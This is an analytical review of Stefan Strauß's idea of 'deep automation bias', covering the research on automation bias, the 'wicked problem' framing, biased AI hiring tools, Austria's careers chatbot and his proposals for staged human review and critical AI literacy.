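# Stefan Strauß on deep automation bias as a wicked problem of AI

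## From automation bias to "deep automation bias", up to 2018

Deep automation bias is a term from research on the social effects of artificial intelligence. Stefan Strauß introduced it in the article *From Big Data to Deep Learning* (2018). Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. Deep automation bias is the same tendency made worse by AI systems that are hard to check or control because they are complex and opaque and their behaviour changes. A system is opaque when users, and often experts, have difficulty seeing how it reached its output.

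Strauß is a researcher at the Institute of Technology Assessment of the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna. Technology assessment studies the social effects of technologies to advise the public and policymakers. Before he turned to AI, he wrote about big data, the mass collection and analysis of machine-readable information, and much of his suspicion of AI carries over from that work.

### What the older research found

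Automation bias first drew attention in aviation, where it can lead pilots to make two kinds of error. They make an error of omission when they miss a fault because the warning system fails to flag it, and an error of commission when they take a wrong action because the system recommends it. A related problem is complacency, the failure to monitor automation that usually works.

Researchers had mostly treated automation bias and complacency as separate subjects until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias occurs when a decision aid is imperfect, and it affects teams as well as individuals. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to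 both. They also found that experts are susceptible as well as novices, that practice alone does not eliminate complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

It is harder to say how much damage the bias does. For a doctoral thesis at City University London, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) searched five databases, screened 13,821 papers and included 74 studies, most of them from healthcare and aviation. (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt also published the review as a journal article in 2012.) The studies' findings conflict on some basic points. Two found more errors of commission than of omission, while an aviation study counted 55% omissions and no commissions. Some found that training helps and another found that it does not. Several reported that complacency grows when a system is highly but not perfectly reliable, so users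 can become less watchful as a system improves.

Only four of the studies, all from healthcare, were good enough and similar enough to pool. In three of them, clinicians read electrocardiograms with or without a computer's interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten. When the computer's output was wrong, the clinicians who saw it made errors in 231 of 427 cases, compared with 172 of 407 in the comparison groups. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so bad advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. But the comparison groups also made errors, in 42% of cases, so the computer accounts for only a minority of the errors.

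A cleaner measure is to ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice, and count how often a right answer becomes a wrong one. In four further studies of this kind, Goddard found that this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. The same systems often did more good than harm. In one of the four studies, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of cases switched from right to wrong.

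Goddard then ran an experiment with this before-and-after design, which the same three authors published in 2014. Twenty-six British general practitioners each worked through 20 simulated prescribing cases, half of medium difficulty and half hard, for 520 decisions in total. They wrote a prescription, saw advice from a simulated decision support system, and could then change the prescription. The advice was correct 70% of the time. Accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. After seeing the advice, doctors switched from a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of decisions and from right to wrong in 5.2%.

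That 5.2% looks small partly because it is a share of all 520 cases, and the advice was wrong in only 156 of them. The doctors were initially right in about half of all cases. If they were also initially right in about half of the cases with wrong advice, and if every harmful switch followed wrong advice, then doctors who were initially right and received wrong advice switched from right to wrong about one time in three.

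The doctors' trust in this particular system, their confidence in their own decisions and the difficulty of the case all influenced how often they switched. Less experienced doctors switched more, but they did not show more automation bias. Age and general trust in such systems made no significant difference. The experiment was small. Goddard had to drop a planned test of time pressure because too few doctors responded, and harmful switches were so rare that their causes were hard to analyse.

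Lyell and Coiera's systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found the bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, where checking the computer's output took a lot of mental effort, which they call verification complexity. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had usually attributed the bias to juggling tasks. One weakness in the review's evidence is that few of the studies tested the bias for statistical significance against a control group. Still, if Lyell and Coiera are right, people skip the check because it takes a lot of effort, and a technology that makes checking harder should make the bias worse, which is roughly what Strauß's argument assumes.

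### Written rules and learned weights

It also depends on the difference between two ways of building a computer system. A rule-based system follows rules that people wrote. A prescribing program, for example, might contain a rule that a patient on one blood thinner should not get a second. When the program raises an alarm, a pharmacist or a programmer can find that rule, read it and decide whether it is wrong or out of date. There may be thousands of rules, and some may conflict, but someone with enough patience can trace an output back to its cause.

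A neural network learns from examples rather than following rules written by developers. Developers choose its structure, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. They then run examples through it, such as heart traces labelled with the correct diagnosis. After each round, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to change the weights to bring the output closer to the right answer. After enough rounds, the network can classify traces that were not among the examples. Deep learning is this procedure with many layers (Strauß mentions an image recognition network with 22). Training also determines which features of the raw data matter, a job engineers used to do by hand. The output is typically a set of probabilities, calculated using a very large collection of numbers. Engineers can print out every one of these numbers but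 can't read a reason for the output from any of them.

One study in Goddard's review found that people relied on a decision aid more appropriately once they knew how it reasoned. Designers can apply this remedy to a rule-based system by showing users the rule, but a neural network has no such rule to show.

### The 2018 article

Strauß had described most of the idea a year earlier, but had not yet named it "deep automation bias". In the slides for a June 2017 talk in Vienna, *Wenn Maschinen lernen zu lernen* ("When machines learn to learn"), Strauß (2017) warned of blind trust in the competence of machines and of autonomous systems that people can hardly interpret or verify. He also warned that people could come to accept errors automatically.

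*From Big Data to Deep Learning* names deep automation bias and defines it as the familiar human tendency to trust automated technology blindly, combined with the technology's growing complexity and opacity, which make it increasingly hard to check whether it works properly, "even for experts". Strauß grants that any technology is a black box to most of its users. An expert can still step in when a rule-based system breaks, because the system is predictable and therefore verifiable. But the expert may understand a self-learning system no better than the user does, and then nobody in society can hold the system to account.

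So the word "deep" adds a claim about machines to an older claim about people. Classic automation bias assumes that a competent person could have caught the error and didn't. In deep automation bias the competent person may no longer be able to. Strauß also adds instability. A rule-based system is at least relatively stable in what it does, so designers can learn how people over-rely on it and adjust the design. A system that goes on improving itself can outrun such fixes. (This part of the argument covers fewer systems than the part about opacity, since many networks stop learning on release and change only when the developer ships a new version.)

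Strauß's clearest illustration came later, in *Deep Automation Bias* (2021). An ordinary autopilot follows rules, and airlines can limit the bias it causes with extensive training and controls that let the pilot take over quickly. The paper contrasts this with a hypothetical deep learning autopilot that constantly re-optimises the route and gives the pilots no effective way to intervene. They would lag behind its decisions, and their corrections would conflict with its next move. Even a full explanation of its behaviour would be useless to them if they could not act on it.

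The argument still has a gap, because checking an answer is different from checking the system that produced it. The clinicians in the electrocardiogram studies could compare the software's reading with the trace without knowing how the software worked, and they could have done the same if a neural network had produced the reading. Strauß partly concedes this when he writes that predictability may be irrelevant to non-expert users, who need an expert anyway. Opacity should therefore matter most where the user has nothing independent to check the output against, as with a score that forecasts whether a borrower will repay. It should also make it harder for engineers and auditors to find out what went wrong.

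### Why people trust what they cannot check

Strauß draws on the ELIZA effect for the human half of the definition. The effect is the tendency to assume, without noticing, that a computer's behaviour is analogous to a person's. It is named after ELIZA, a program written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in 1966. In its best-known role, ELIZA parodied a psychotherapist by turning the patient's statements into questions. For example, it answered a complaint about a sore leg with "Why do you say your leg hurts?" Although the program understood nothing, many people took it seriously, and some psychologists considered using it in therapy. This shocked Weizenbaum, who became a strong critic of AI.

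Strauß treats the effect as one source of automation bias, because people who credit a machine with understanding expect too much of it and question it too little. He suspects that the effect also influences some developers. A smart speaker that is pleasant to talk to seems simpler than it is, and in his view ease of use does not make a system more controllable.

He then divides deep automation bias into three connected problems: poor machine learning, a lack of accountability that makes misinterpretation more likely, and a conflict between human and machine autonomy.

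Strauß starts from the premise that the output of machine learning can be no better than its input. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people it talked to, was soon posting racist and sexist messages. Companies try to get better data from the public, for example through website tests in which visitors prove they are human by typing out a distorted word or picking out street signs. The companies then use the answers to train image and text recognition, often without the visitors' knowledge, and Strauß objects that the visitors never had the chance to make an informed decision. Better data would not resolve all his concerns, because every model reduces the thing it models to something computable, and he considers this an ethical problem when that thing is a person's behaviour.

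The most useful idea in the article is a loop within the accountability problem. Because training settles the features automatically, people find it hard to judge how the system arrived at a result or how plausible the result is. Strauß quotes Joel Dudley, who built such models for healthcare, as saying "we don't know how they work". People who cannot see how the machine works are tempted to trust that it works well, so opacity strengthens the bias that lets errors go unnoticed. Speed makes this worse, since the machine usually finishes its calculation before a person could begin to examine it. Strauß reports no experiment on the loop. It fits Lyell and Coiera's finding about the effort of checking, but people could also distrust an opaque system, and he does not say when to expect trust instead.

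His argument about autonomy is philosophical. Autonomy in Kant's sense means self-rule, which Kant tied to the duty to act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. Strauß holds that machines compute but cannot judge, so people who let machines decide on their own give up ethical control over the result. Most of his cases here concern discrimination and surveillance. For instance, a facial recognition system at a Champions League football game in Wales produced 2,470 possible matches with wanted criminals, 2,297 of them false. That is alarming, but it is weak evidence for automation bias, because somebody must have checked the matches to know that they were false.

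Beyond individual decisions, Strauß fears an incremental "normalisation" of society. AI works best in a formalised world, with clear categories and plenty of numbers. The more a society depends on it, the stronger the pressure to rearrange life to suit the machines and to overlook whatever they cannot compute, such as intuition or feeling. People become more transparent and predictable to systems that they find increasingly inscrutable. This is a claim about institutions over decades, so the experiments on automation bias, which last about an hour and have a known right answer, can neither support nor refute it.

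In the article's section on deep automation bias, whose title includes the question "A Wicked Problem?", Strauß borrows the planning theorists' term for social problems that have no definitive formulation and no clear stopping point. He argues in a single sentence that deep automation bias is wicked because its parts depend on one another in complex ways, requirements and contexts keep changing, and it can make people less and less certain whether the AI is working properly.

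## The 2021 article: why the problem is called wicked and what causes it

Strauß expanded that one sentence into a full argument in April 2021. He begins with the large field of research on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, where much of the effort at the time went into debiasing, meaning technical methods for removing unfair patterns from data or models. He considers this work relevant but thinks it treats a social problem as a technical fault. He wants people to assess automation instead, because all the biased systems have it in common.

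### Where debiasing falls short

Engineers who want to make a system fair first need to know what fairness is, and the literature offers several definitions, some of which contradict each other. Transparency is also ambiguous. To a designer it can mean hiding details so that users aren't overwhelmed, while most other people take it to mean that they can understand the system.

Bias can also come from outside the data and the model. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished preexisting, technical and emergent bias. Preexisting bias enters a system from society, through its developers' prejudices or common practice, usually without anyone intending it. Technical bias comes from the limits of the design, such as a rule that reduces a social value to a crude formula. Emergent bias appears only in use, when a system does not suit its users or setting.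 Strauß gives the example of an algorithm that allocates resources well in the hospital it was designed for but badly in a small rural clinic. An engineer who examined it only at the hospital might not find the problem.

Strauß thinks debiasing can make matters worse. If a system looks for its own bias and corrects it while running, its users face two processes they cannot follow, the bias and the correction, and each may distort the other. This is plausible, but he gives no example, and it applies only to automatic correction during operation. A developer who rebalances the training data once, before release, and publishes the change does not make the system more opaque.

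He also criticizes the field a little too harshly. In *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020), which he cites, Simon, Wong and Rieder call for people to remedy the social origins of bias as well as detect it in software. Strauß acknowledges that several scholars see bias as more than a technical issue, so his complaint is about where most of the effort goes.

Strauß argues that the many forms of bias have automation in common, so an assessment should start with how a system automates a task and how that affects the people around it. This fails as an account of what causes bias, because prejudice in hiring is older than computers, and a feature that every AI system shares cannot explain why some discriminate and others don't.

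Strauß's claim works better as an explanation of why bias goes uncorrected. A biased score does harm when someone acts on it, and a person who checks the score first may prevent that. If automation discourages checking, every kind of bias is more likely to go uncorrected. This is the most sensible reading of "metarisk", his word for a risk that gives rise to other risks. He also takes up Alexis Tsoukiàs's 2020 remark that automation is a choice. Whoever makes that choice should therefore be able to give reasons for it.

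### Testing the word "wicked"

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, contrasted the "wicked" problems of social policy, such as street crime, with the "tame" problems that science was developed to solve. Finding a checkmate in five moves is tame because everyone can tell what the task is and when it is done. Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. They also held that a pluralistic society has no objective definition of equity, a difficulty similar to that of defining fairness.

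Strauß lists all ten and concedes that some may not apply to AI seen purely as engineering, since an AI system has a definite architecture and boundaries. His answer is that a system in use interacts with its surroundings, so it makes no sense to treat it as closed. He does not go through the list and ask which properties his own problem has. Taken one at a time, they fit unevenly:

| Property of a wicked problem | Does deep automation bias have it? |
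|---|---|
| It has no definitive formulation | Partly. Experimenters can define automation bias well enough to count it, but Strauß offers no measure of the "deep" part. |
| It has no stopping rule | Yes. A system that passes a check today can fail after an update or in a new setting. |
| Solutions are not simply true or false | In hiring, yes, because a good choice depends on values. Much less so in reading a heart trace. |
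| No immediate or final test of a solution exists | Partly. An experiment can show within an hour whether a warning reduces errors, but not what years of reliance do. |
| Every attempt counts, with no room for trial and error | Mostly no. Developers can test on old cases and withdraw a bad update, though a rejected applicant does not get the interview back. |
| No complete list of possible solutions exists | Yes. |
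| It is essentially unique | Mostly no. Pilots and clinicians make the same kinds of error. |
| It is a symptom of another problem | Yes. Understaffing and time pressure can both lead people to skip the check. |
| People can explain it in several ways, and the explanation determines the remedy | Yes. |
| Planners have no right to be wrong | Yes, for those who decide to use the system. |

Five of the ten properties of wicked problems fit deep automation bias, but two of those five would fit almost any serious practical problem: the possible solutions can't be fully listed, and planners are responsible for the consequences of their actions.

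The property about competing explanations fits automation bias best. If people skip the check because they are juggling tasks, the remedy is to give them fewer tasks, but if they skip it because it takes too much effort, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests, the remedy is a system that is easier to check. *What is wrong with automation bias* (2026) attributes the problem to operators who stop using their own judgement when they have a duty to use it, and proposes design tools that add friction to make them think. The explanation a hospital accepted would determine whether it hired more staff or bought different software.

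The label "wicked" is useful as a warning to employers and ministries not to expect one fix to solve the problem. It does not establish that AI makes automation bias worse, which is the claim behind the word "deep". Strauß says the core of a wicked problem is the gap between a determinate design and the indeterminate world it acts on, and that this gap exists with every technology. He argues that AI widens the gap because so much automation pressures people to become machine-readable. But a rule-based program for assessing welfare claims would qualify as wicked for much the same reasons. The label also does not show that technical fixes are futile, since parts of the problem are tame and worth fixing.

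### A cockpit and a job interview

Strauß considers an imagined autopilot that pilots cannot override. He concludes that the danger depends on whether a system is plausible, reliable, predictable and open to intervention, as well as on whether someone can explain it.

That is right, but the example is persuasive because the override is missing, and a rule-based autopilot without one would be dangerous too. Even pilots who have controls can rely too much on ordinary automation. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* recounts the crash of a Sriwijaya Air plane in January 2021, which killed 62 people. The Indonesian authorities blamed a faulty autothrottle, the device that sets engine power, and the pilots, whose automation bias had kept them from monitoring the plane themselves.

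For the hiring example, he relied on an investigation that Bavaria's public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, had published two months earlier. Its journalists tested software from Retorio, a Munich start-up, that produces a personality profile from an applicant's video. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how they made several hundred clips and changed one factor at a time. An actress gave the same answers in the same manner while wearing different outfits, and video producers altered recordings of a more diverse group of people.

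The scores covered the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, glasses lowered the actress's score for conscientiousness, and a headscarf greatly lowered her score for neuroticism. In a darkened video, a Black woman scored lower on agreeableness and higher on neuroticism. An Asian man scored as much more conscientious and much less neurotic with a bookshelf or art behind him than with a plain background. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the developers say the software also analyses voice and speech. Retorio replied that such factors count in a normal job interview too.

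Strauß retells this loosely. He writes that the software computed a qualification score and rated people in front of bookshelves as better qualified, whereas the journalists had measured personality scores. How much a score mattered depended on the employer. MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* quotes Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger as saying that the product is "not an automatic filter". A customer, Mark Gray, treated its evaluation as one data point among many. But Retorio says on its website that clients use the product in pre-screening, the stage that worries Strauß. The broadcaster tested the software and not the recruiters, so it found algorithmic bias rather than automation bias, and the recruiter who accepts the preselection without question is hypothetical.

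Even so, the tests show why a careful recruiter might miss the fault. MIT Technology Review had a reporter apply for an invented job and answer by reading out a German Wikipedia entry. One tool, MyInterview, rated her a 73% match for the job, and another, Curious Thing, gave her 6 out of 9 for English. MyInterview also supplied a transcript that rendered the German as English gibberish, so a recruiter who opened it would have seen at once that something was wrong. The bookshelf effect leaves no such trace, because a recruiter has only one video and one score for each applicant and can't compare them with the result for the same person in front of a bare wall.

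The journalists found the effect by comparing outputs, without looking inside the software, so outsiders may still be able to test an opaque system that its users find hard to check. The opacity here is also partly commercial, since a recruiter would know just as little about a rule-based scoring program whose rules were kept secret. In the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue*, the researcher Eleanor Drage complains that companies face little accountability for how they build or test these products.

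Strauß uses the case mainly to show the limits of repairing such software. If the developer made it ignore the background, other irrelevant criteria could still affect the score. The broadcaster's results support this, since glasses, a headscarf and dim lighting all changed the scores. Euan Ong, who helped build a toy version of such a tool at Cambridge, says in AIhub's *Studying AI recruitment tools, race, gender, and AI's eradication of difference* (2022) that such tools often pick up spurious links between personality and things like brightness. The American company HireVue made a similar repair to its real product. Fortune (2021) reported that it stopped analysing facial expressions after heavy criticism, but its assessments still took speech and word choice into account.

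Strauß calls the imagined repair "a one-shot solution to a symptom" of a larger wicked problem. In Rittel and Webber's list, however, "one-shot" means that planners cannot try again, whereas a developer can remove the background, rerun the tests and go on to the next fault. Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2025), in *Behind the Screens*, use counterfactuals to look for bias in AI video interviews, likewise changing one thing and comparing the scores. This is ordinary trial and error, though it may never find every fault. The need for it has grown because, according to Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), employers now widely use AI to assess recorded interviews.

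### The causal model and the loop

Strauß draws the causes of deep automation bias as two overlapping circles, one for the system's behaviour and one for the user's practice. The system circle contains complexity, opacity and unpredictability, which depend on the quality of the data model, the performance of the machine learning and the usability of the product. The user circle contains skills, practical experience, awareness that something could be wrong, and resources, mainly time and knowledge. Each factor is paired with one in the other circle, such as usability with user skills. Uncertainty lies in the overlap and connects the two circles. Overreliance, the classic danger, is at the top of the diagram, and loss of control, where people have no effective way to step in, is at the bottom.

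Hiring shows how the factors can feed one another. Daviet's *Discrimination by AI in algorithmic hiring* describes staff who often receive hundreds of applications for one opening and work under great time pressure. A recruiter who gets a score without reasons and has no time to watch the video can't notice that the score is odd, and so never learns that there is a problem to look for. Even a suspicious recruiter may lack the means to act. Early in 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested the hiring platform Talenteria. Talenteria (2026) replied that its product had developed since then, and gave a recruiter's ability to override the match score as an example.

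The model's central claim is that the risk grows with the mismatch, a conflict between how a system behaves and what its users expect or their setting requires. Strauß refines this claim where he specifies *undetected* mismatches and counts conflicts with law and ethics as well as with users' expectations. Without both refinements, the claim is too simple. Hidden mismatches are the ones that matter, and a large mismatch can be easy to spot because of its size, as the gibberish transcript was. Users' expectations can also be wrong. A recruiter who already believes that people with bookshelves are conscientious would see no conflict between the score and their own expectations, yet the applicant in front of the bare wall would still lose out.

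His evidence for the user's side comes from the older experiments, whose results are less clear-cut than the diagram. He lists inexperience as a cause of overreliance, but Goddard's less experienced doctors did not show more automation bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts succumb too. He supports the system's side mostly by reasoning. The diagram also doesn't show how the factors combine. FernUniversität in Hagen's *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem* describes a legal research project that uses a similar pair of factors, the difficulty of verifying the system and the user's ability to verify it. According to the project, neither can compensate for the other. If so, training users cannot make up for a system that is impossible to verify.

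The 2018 article described a loop in which opacity leads people to trust a system, and trust leads them to let its errors pass. The 2021 article extends this loop to society. When a system behaves unpredictably, decisions based on it become unreliable. People are under pressure to adapt to the system, and they tolerate its failures because they have no better choice. Society then depends on it more, which leaves even fewer alternatives. In hiring, for example, applicants might start buying bookshelves to suit the system while employers let go of the staff who used to read applications, until returning to human readers became expensive.

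This loop is not inevitable. HireVue dropped its facial analysis under public pressure, and Inverse notes that Amazon abandoned an AI hiring process that discriminated against women. In both cases, somebody had detected or at least suspected the fault and still had an alternative. The loop is most plausible where nobody suspects a fault and no alternative remains, but Strauß does not trace any case through it from start to finish.

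### Learning methods and changing rules

Strauß bases part of his case for calling automation bias "deep" on a ranking of machine learning methods by how much they automate. He puts supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, at the bottom. Above it are unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from feedback on its actions. He puts deep learning at the top because it can involve algorithms that optimise themselves.

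This mixes up two classifications. "Supervised" describes where the training signal comes from, and "deep" refers only to the number of layers. Systems are often both, such as a deep network trained on labelled heart traces. The hiring tools are probably both too, since Ong describes them as trained to predict personality from images of people. If so, the main real example of deep automation bias involves the kind of learning that Strauß ranks lowest.

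The way a model learned is also a poor guide to how much it does without a person. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. Strauß finds such scales of limited use because they describe what a system automates but not where human scrutiny matters. Yet they account for how independently a system acts, which his ranking misses. For example, a simple supervised model that rejects loan applications by itself gives people less opportunity to check its decisions than a deep network whose output a radiologist compares with the scan.

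His other doubtful premise is that the systems rewrite their own rules. He asks how anyone can scrutinise a system that "dynamically changes its algorithmic rule sets". Some systems do learn while in use, but many stop learning on release. Those may still be opaque, but their rules stay fixed, so an auditor can run the same cases through them at different times.

The best reply on Strauß's behalf is that a fixed model is soon replaced. When Privacy International reported its tests, which were only months old, Talenteria answered that it had since adopted updated AI models and new scoring logic, so some results might not reflect the current product. *Humanless Resources* adds that the platform integrates OpenAI's ChatGPT, so its behaviour may also depend on a second company's releases. For an employer, who controls neither company's updates, the system does keep changing.

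The worry still applies after this reply, but in a different form. Updates come in steps that a vendor can announce, so an employer can test again after each one. A system that learned continuously would have no clear point for retesting. New data are harder to deal with, because they can change the results while the model stays the same. If enough applicants read about the bookshelf and put one behind them, the same software will rank them differently, and the vendor will have no update to announce.

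## Strauß's remedies: staged review and critical AI literacy, 2021 to the present

If software's results can change without an update, somebody has to keep checking it after the employer buys it. Strauß outlines a way to do this at the end of the April 2021 article. He presents it as a draft heuristic, a rough aid for spotting problems, and hopes that people without technical training can use it too.

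### Four checks and a rule for switching off

The procedure covers a system's input, its output and the action that follows. The input may be false, or correct but incomprehensible to the people who work with it. The output may be invalid and go uncorrected. The action may be illegal or unsuitable for the setting even when the system runs as its developers intended.

Reviewers examine all three for four qualities. Explicability means that people can understand how the system behaves. Validity means that it operates correctly and its information is accurate. Plausibility means that the results are technically correct and that users can interpret them without doubting how the system produced them or whether it could reproduce them. Acceptability means that the behaviour and its outcome suit the setting, including its legal and ethical requirements.

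Reviewers go on to the next check if they have no significant doubt. Otherwise they call in a board of experts, which examines the whole system, including its design and its results in different settings. Strauß wants the board to combine technical, organisational, legal and ethical skills. If the open question is legal or ethical, the system also needs a compliance check and should be out of operation until it is finished. He recommends frequent in-depth reviews even when nobody has noticed a fault, which makes sense for software whose results can drift.

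The procedure requires a human in the loop, a person who reviews the system's operation and can intervene. This person need not be a developer but must understand the system and its effects where people use it. Ideally, several people share the job.

The rule about switching off is the best part of the proposal. Without it, an organisation can keep a doubtful system running throughout the investigation, while applicants or patients suffer the consequences. But Strauß does not say what counts as a significant doubt, how often regular reviews should take place or who has the authority to stop the system. Earlier in the same article he complains that many guidelines on AI ethics are impractical, and some of that criticism applies to his own procedure.

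The staged review also has a more basic gap, because its checks examine the system, while automation bias is something users do. Strauß concludes that if a system passes every check, the reviewers have observed no risk of deep automation bias. But users can grow less watchful as a system improves, so a good system could pass all four checks while its users miss its rare errors. To detect this, reviewers would also have to test the users, for example by slipping known errors into ordinary work and counting how many people accept them.

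### The careers chatbot

Strauß (2024), in *CAIL*, the final report of a project on AI at work, describes a case to which the four checks can be applied. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, offered job seekers Berufsinfomat, a chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. Its faults came to light soon after its release. It gave men and women different career recommendations that repeated gender stereotypes, and some of its answers were wrong or misleading. It also had data protection problems, and the website warned people not to enter personal data. The AMS promised to fix the faults. Strauß thinks the developers could have avoided many of them, and he uses the case to illustrate a mismatch.

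The employment service rates its chatbot much more highly. In an interview published by the AMS, Thomas Mader, who is responsible for careers information there, calls the chatbot a powerful answer to the challenges AI poses for his field.

Strauß did not apply his procedure to the chatbot, so this is only an illustration based on the faults he reports. Explicability is an immediate problem. The AMS could say what kind of model it was using and what the chatbot was for, but it could hardly explain why a particular woman received a particular suggestion. On a strict reading, the chatbot fails this requirement and the case goes to a board, which can't explain the suggestion either.

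Validity is easier to check because the AMS has its own specialists in careers information. They could ask the chatbot about occupations they know well and look for mistakes.

Reviewers could easily miss the worst fault, unequal treatment by gender, at the plausibility check. Suppose the chatbot recommends nursing to a woman and engineering to a man with the same grades and interests. Each answer sounds reasonable, and each job seeker sees only one. To find the fault, reviewers would have to ask the same question twice and change only the gender, as Bavaria's public broadcaster did with clothes and bookshelves. Strauß does not mention such comparisons in his description of the check.

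After making the comparison, the reviewers would have an obvious ethical objection to raise at the acceptability check. They would also have a legal question, since people who want career advice naturally talk about themselves and the website told them not to enter personal data. Under Strauß's rule, the AMS should then have taken the chatbot offline until it had settled both points.

The last check is therefore the most useful here and the first the least useful. Strauß says the levels are "not necessarily iterative", so reviewers of a public chatbot could reasonably start with acceptability.

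They would still know little about what job seekers do with the advice. The chatbot can only advise a job seeker, who might then give up on an occupation. Strauß does not report how many people followed bad advice. Like the hiring software, the chatbot is an example of a biased system, but whether its users showed automation bias is unknown.

### From a procedure to a skill

Strauß had already mentioned critical AI literacy in the April article. It is the ability to judge what an AI system does, whether it suits a task, and when to reject its output or not use it. *Don't let me be misunderstood*, a second article whose full title includes the phrase, appeared in the technology assessment journal *TATuP* in December 2021. It offers a framework of indicators for detecting mismatches, meant to make people more aware of the problem in their everyday work. Users who know the indicators can apply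 them to every decision, while a review board meets only occasionally.

He then studied the idea in workplaces. The project ran from January 2023 to October 2024, with money from the digitalisation fund of the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW) project page, *Technology competence for the constructive use of AI-based technology in companies*, the project started from the assumption that AI can increase the risk of automation bias. Strauß read the literature and, between June 2023 and March 2024, conducted 12 interviews with experts from fields such as journalism, computing, finance, medicine and education. He discussed the interim results in two workshops with labour experts and works council members, who represent staff within a company.

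All 12 interviewees confirmed that people in their fields misjudge AI output. Interviews like these can identify where these misjudgements happen and what people think causes them, but not how common they are or whether people make more of them with AI than with older software. Agreement from 12 experts is also fairly weak support for a thesis the project had assumed from the start. The project did not measure whether people with more critical AI literacy catch more errors, which is what an employer would most want to know before paying for training.

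Its most useful finding is a contrast between two ways of using AI. In medicine, specialists use it as a tool for a defined task. A doctor examining a cancer patient may have to go through about 200 images by hand. Software can outline the tumour in advance, and the doctor can look at the outline and disagree with it. In offices, people more often use AI for no particular task, sometimes because a supplier has added it to software they already had. Strauß argues that the vaguer the use, the smaller the benefit and the more likely the problems. This is plausible, because someone without a defined task has no standard for judging the answer.

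The project's framework sorts what employees need to know into three levels: technical, operational, and legal and ethical. It is a teaching aid for non-specialists. The levels roughly match the older checks. How a system works is mainly a technical question, whether its output makes sense depends on the job, and whether anyone should use it is partly a legal and ethical question.

Strauß mainly advises firms to decide what the task is before they introduce AI. They should also count the extra work AI creates and involve employees in the planning. He asks for transparency of use, meaning that people in the firm know where AI is at work and why. Austrian law already helps by requiring employers to tell the works council about automated processing of personal data. According to the experts he interviewed, employers often overlook this duty and the works council has to demand the information.

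Strauß also disagrees with the common advice that firms should build trust in AI. Employees may accept a system that is pleasant to use even if it is useless or illegal. He therefore distinguishes acceptance, an attitude, from acceptability, which depends on whether the system is useful and socially tolerable. He considers critical awareness more important than trust, because trust based on ignorance makes automation bias worse.

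Since then he has mostly taken the argument to new audiences. In *Gesund mit KI?*, a talk at Austria's national public health institute, Strauß (2025) contrasted common promises about AI, such as that it makes no mistakes, with common fears. In a review of its own media coverage, ITA (2026) reports that the press and radio quoted him widely on AI and work in July 2025, and that he considers cognitive work particularly affected.

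### Objections to human review

One objection to staged review is that reviewers are also prone to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it affects experts and teams, so appointing several experts does not remove it. Strauß cites a 2020 study of skin cancer diagnosis by Tschandl and colleagues, in which faulty AI output could mislead specialists. By his account, they recommend that doctors always trust their own judgement more than the machine's. This advice is safe only where the doctor is the better judge. The doctors in Goddard's experiment prescribed correctly more often after seeing the computer's advice, and they would have lost that gain if they had always kept their first answer.

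Unlike ordinary users, board members have the job of looking for faults and don't have to finish a pile of applications at the same time. *What is wrong with automation bias* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, which resembles complacency, from a strong form, in which operators defer to the system because they trust it too much. A board's advantages should help against the weak form but may do less against the strong one. A reviewer who believes the system is more reliable than their own judgment could study a case for an hour and still accept its output.

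Checking also takes time, which many users lack. Even reviewing a sample takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If one output in a hundred is wrong, reviewers who check 50 outputs chosen at random have only about a 40% chance of finding any errors. They would need to check about 300 to raise that chance to 95%, or about 600 if they recognised only half of the errors they saw.

Strauß argues that AI creates new work in maintaining data, checking results and correcting mistakes, and that firms should include this work when they calculate what AI will save them. He makes a similar point in an interview with the employment service AMS, *KI nimmt Arbeit nicht ab, sondern gestaltet diese um* ("AI doesn't take work away but reshapes it"). In his view, the technology isn't worth buying if a firm has no time for the checks. The 2024 report adds that when a system does not suit the job, employees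 may keep using their old methods alongside it, so a tool meant to relieve them gives them two procedures to follow.

Strauß's answer is consistent, but his own findings suggest that many firms will ignore it. His interviewees said that companies often adopt AI because they feel pressure from the market, and such companies have little reason to set aside resources for questioning it. Expertise is also scarce. Strauß cites 2024 figures from Statistics Austria in which 12% of Austrian firms gave a lack of in-house knowledge as a reason for not using AI, the most common reason given. A small firm could hardly fill a board with technical, legal and ethical experts.

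Many organisations could not carry out the rule about switching off either. Strauß warns that suppliers are building AI into standard office software and that customers sometimes can't disable it. He also describes how hard it is to give up such software even when its use is illegal. German, Dutch and EU authorities had repeatedly found that Microsoft's Office 365 broke data protection law, and in March 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor found that the European Commission was using it unlawfully. If the Commission struggled to keep to the law, a company with 30 employees is unlikely to stop using its office software while a board discusses the ethical issues. Strauß suggests considering open-source alternatives, which would at least give customers more control.

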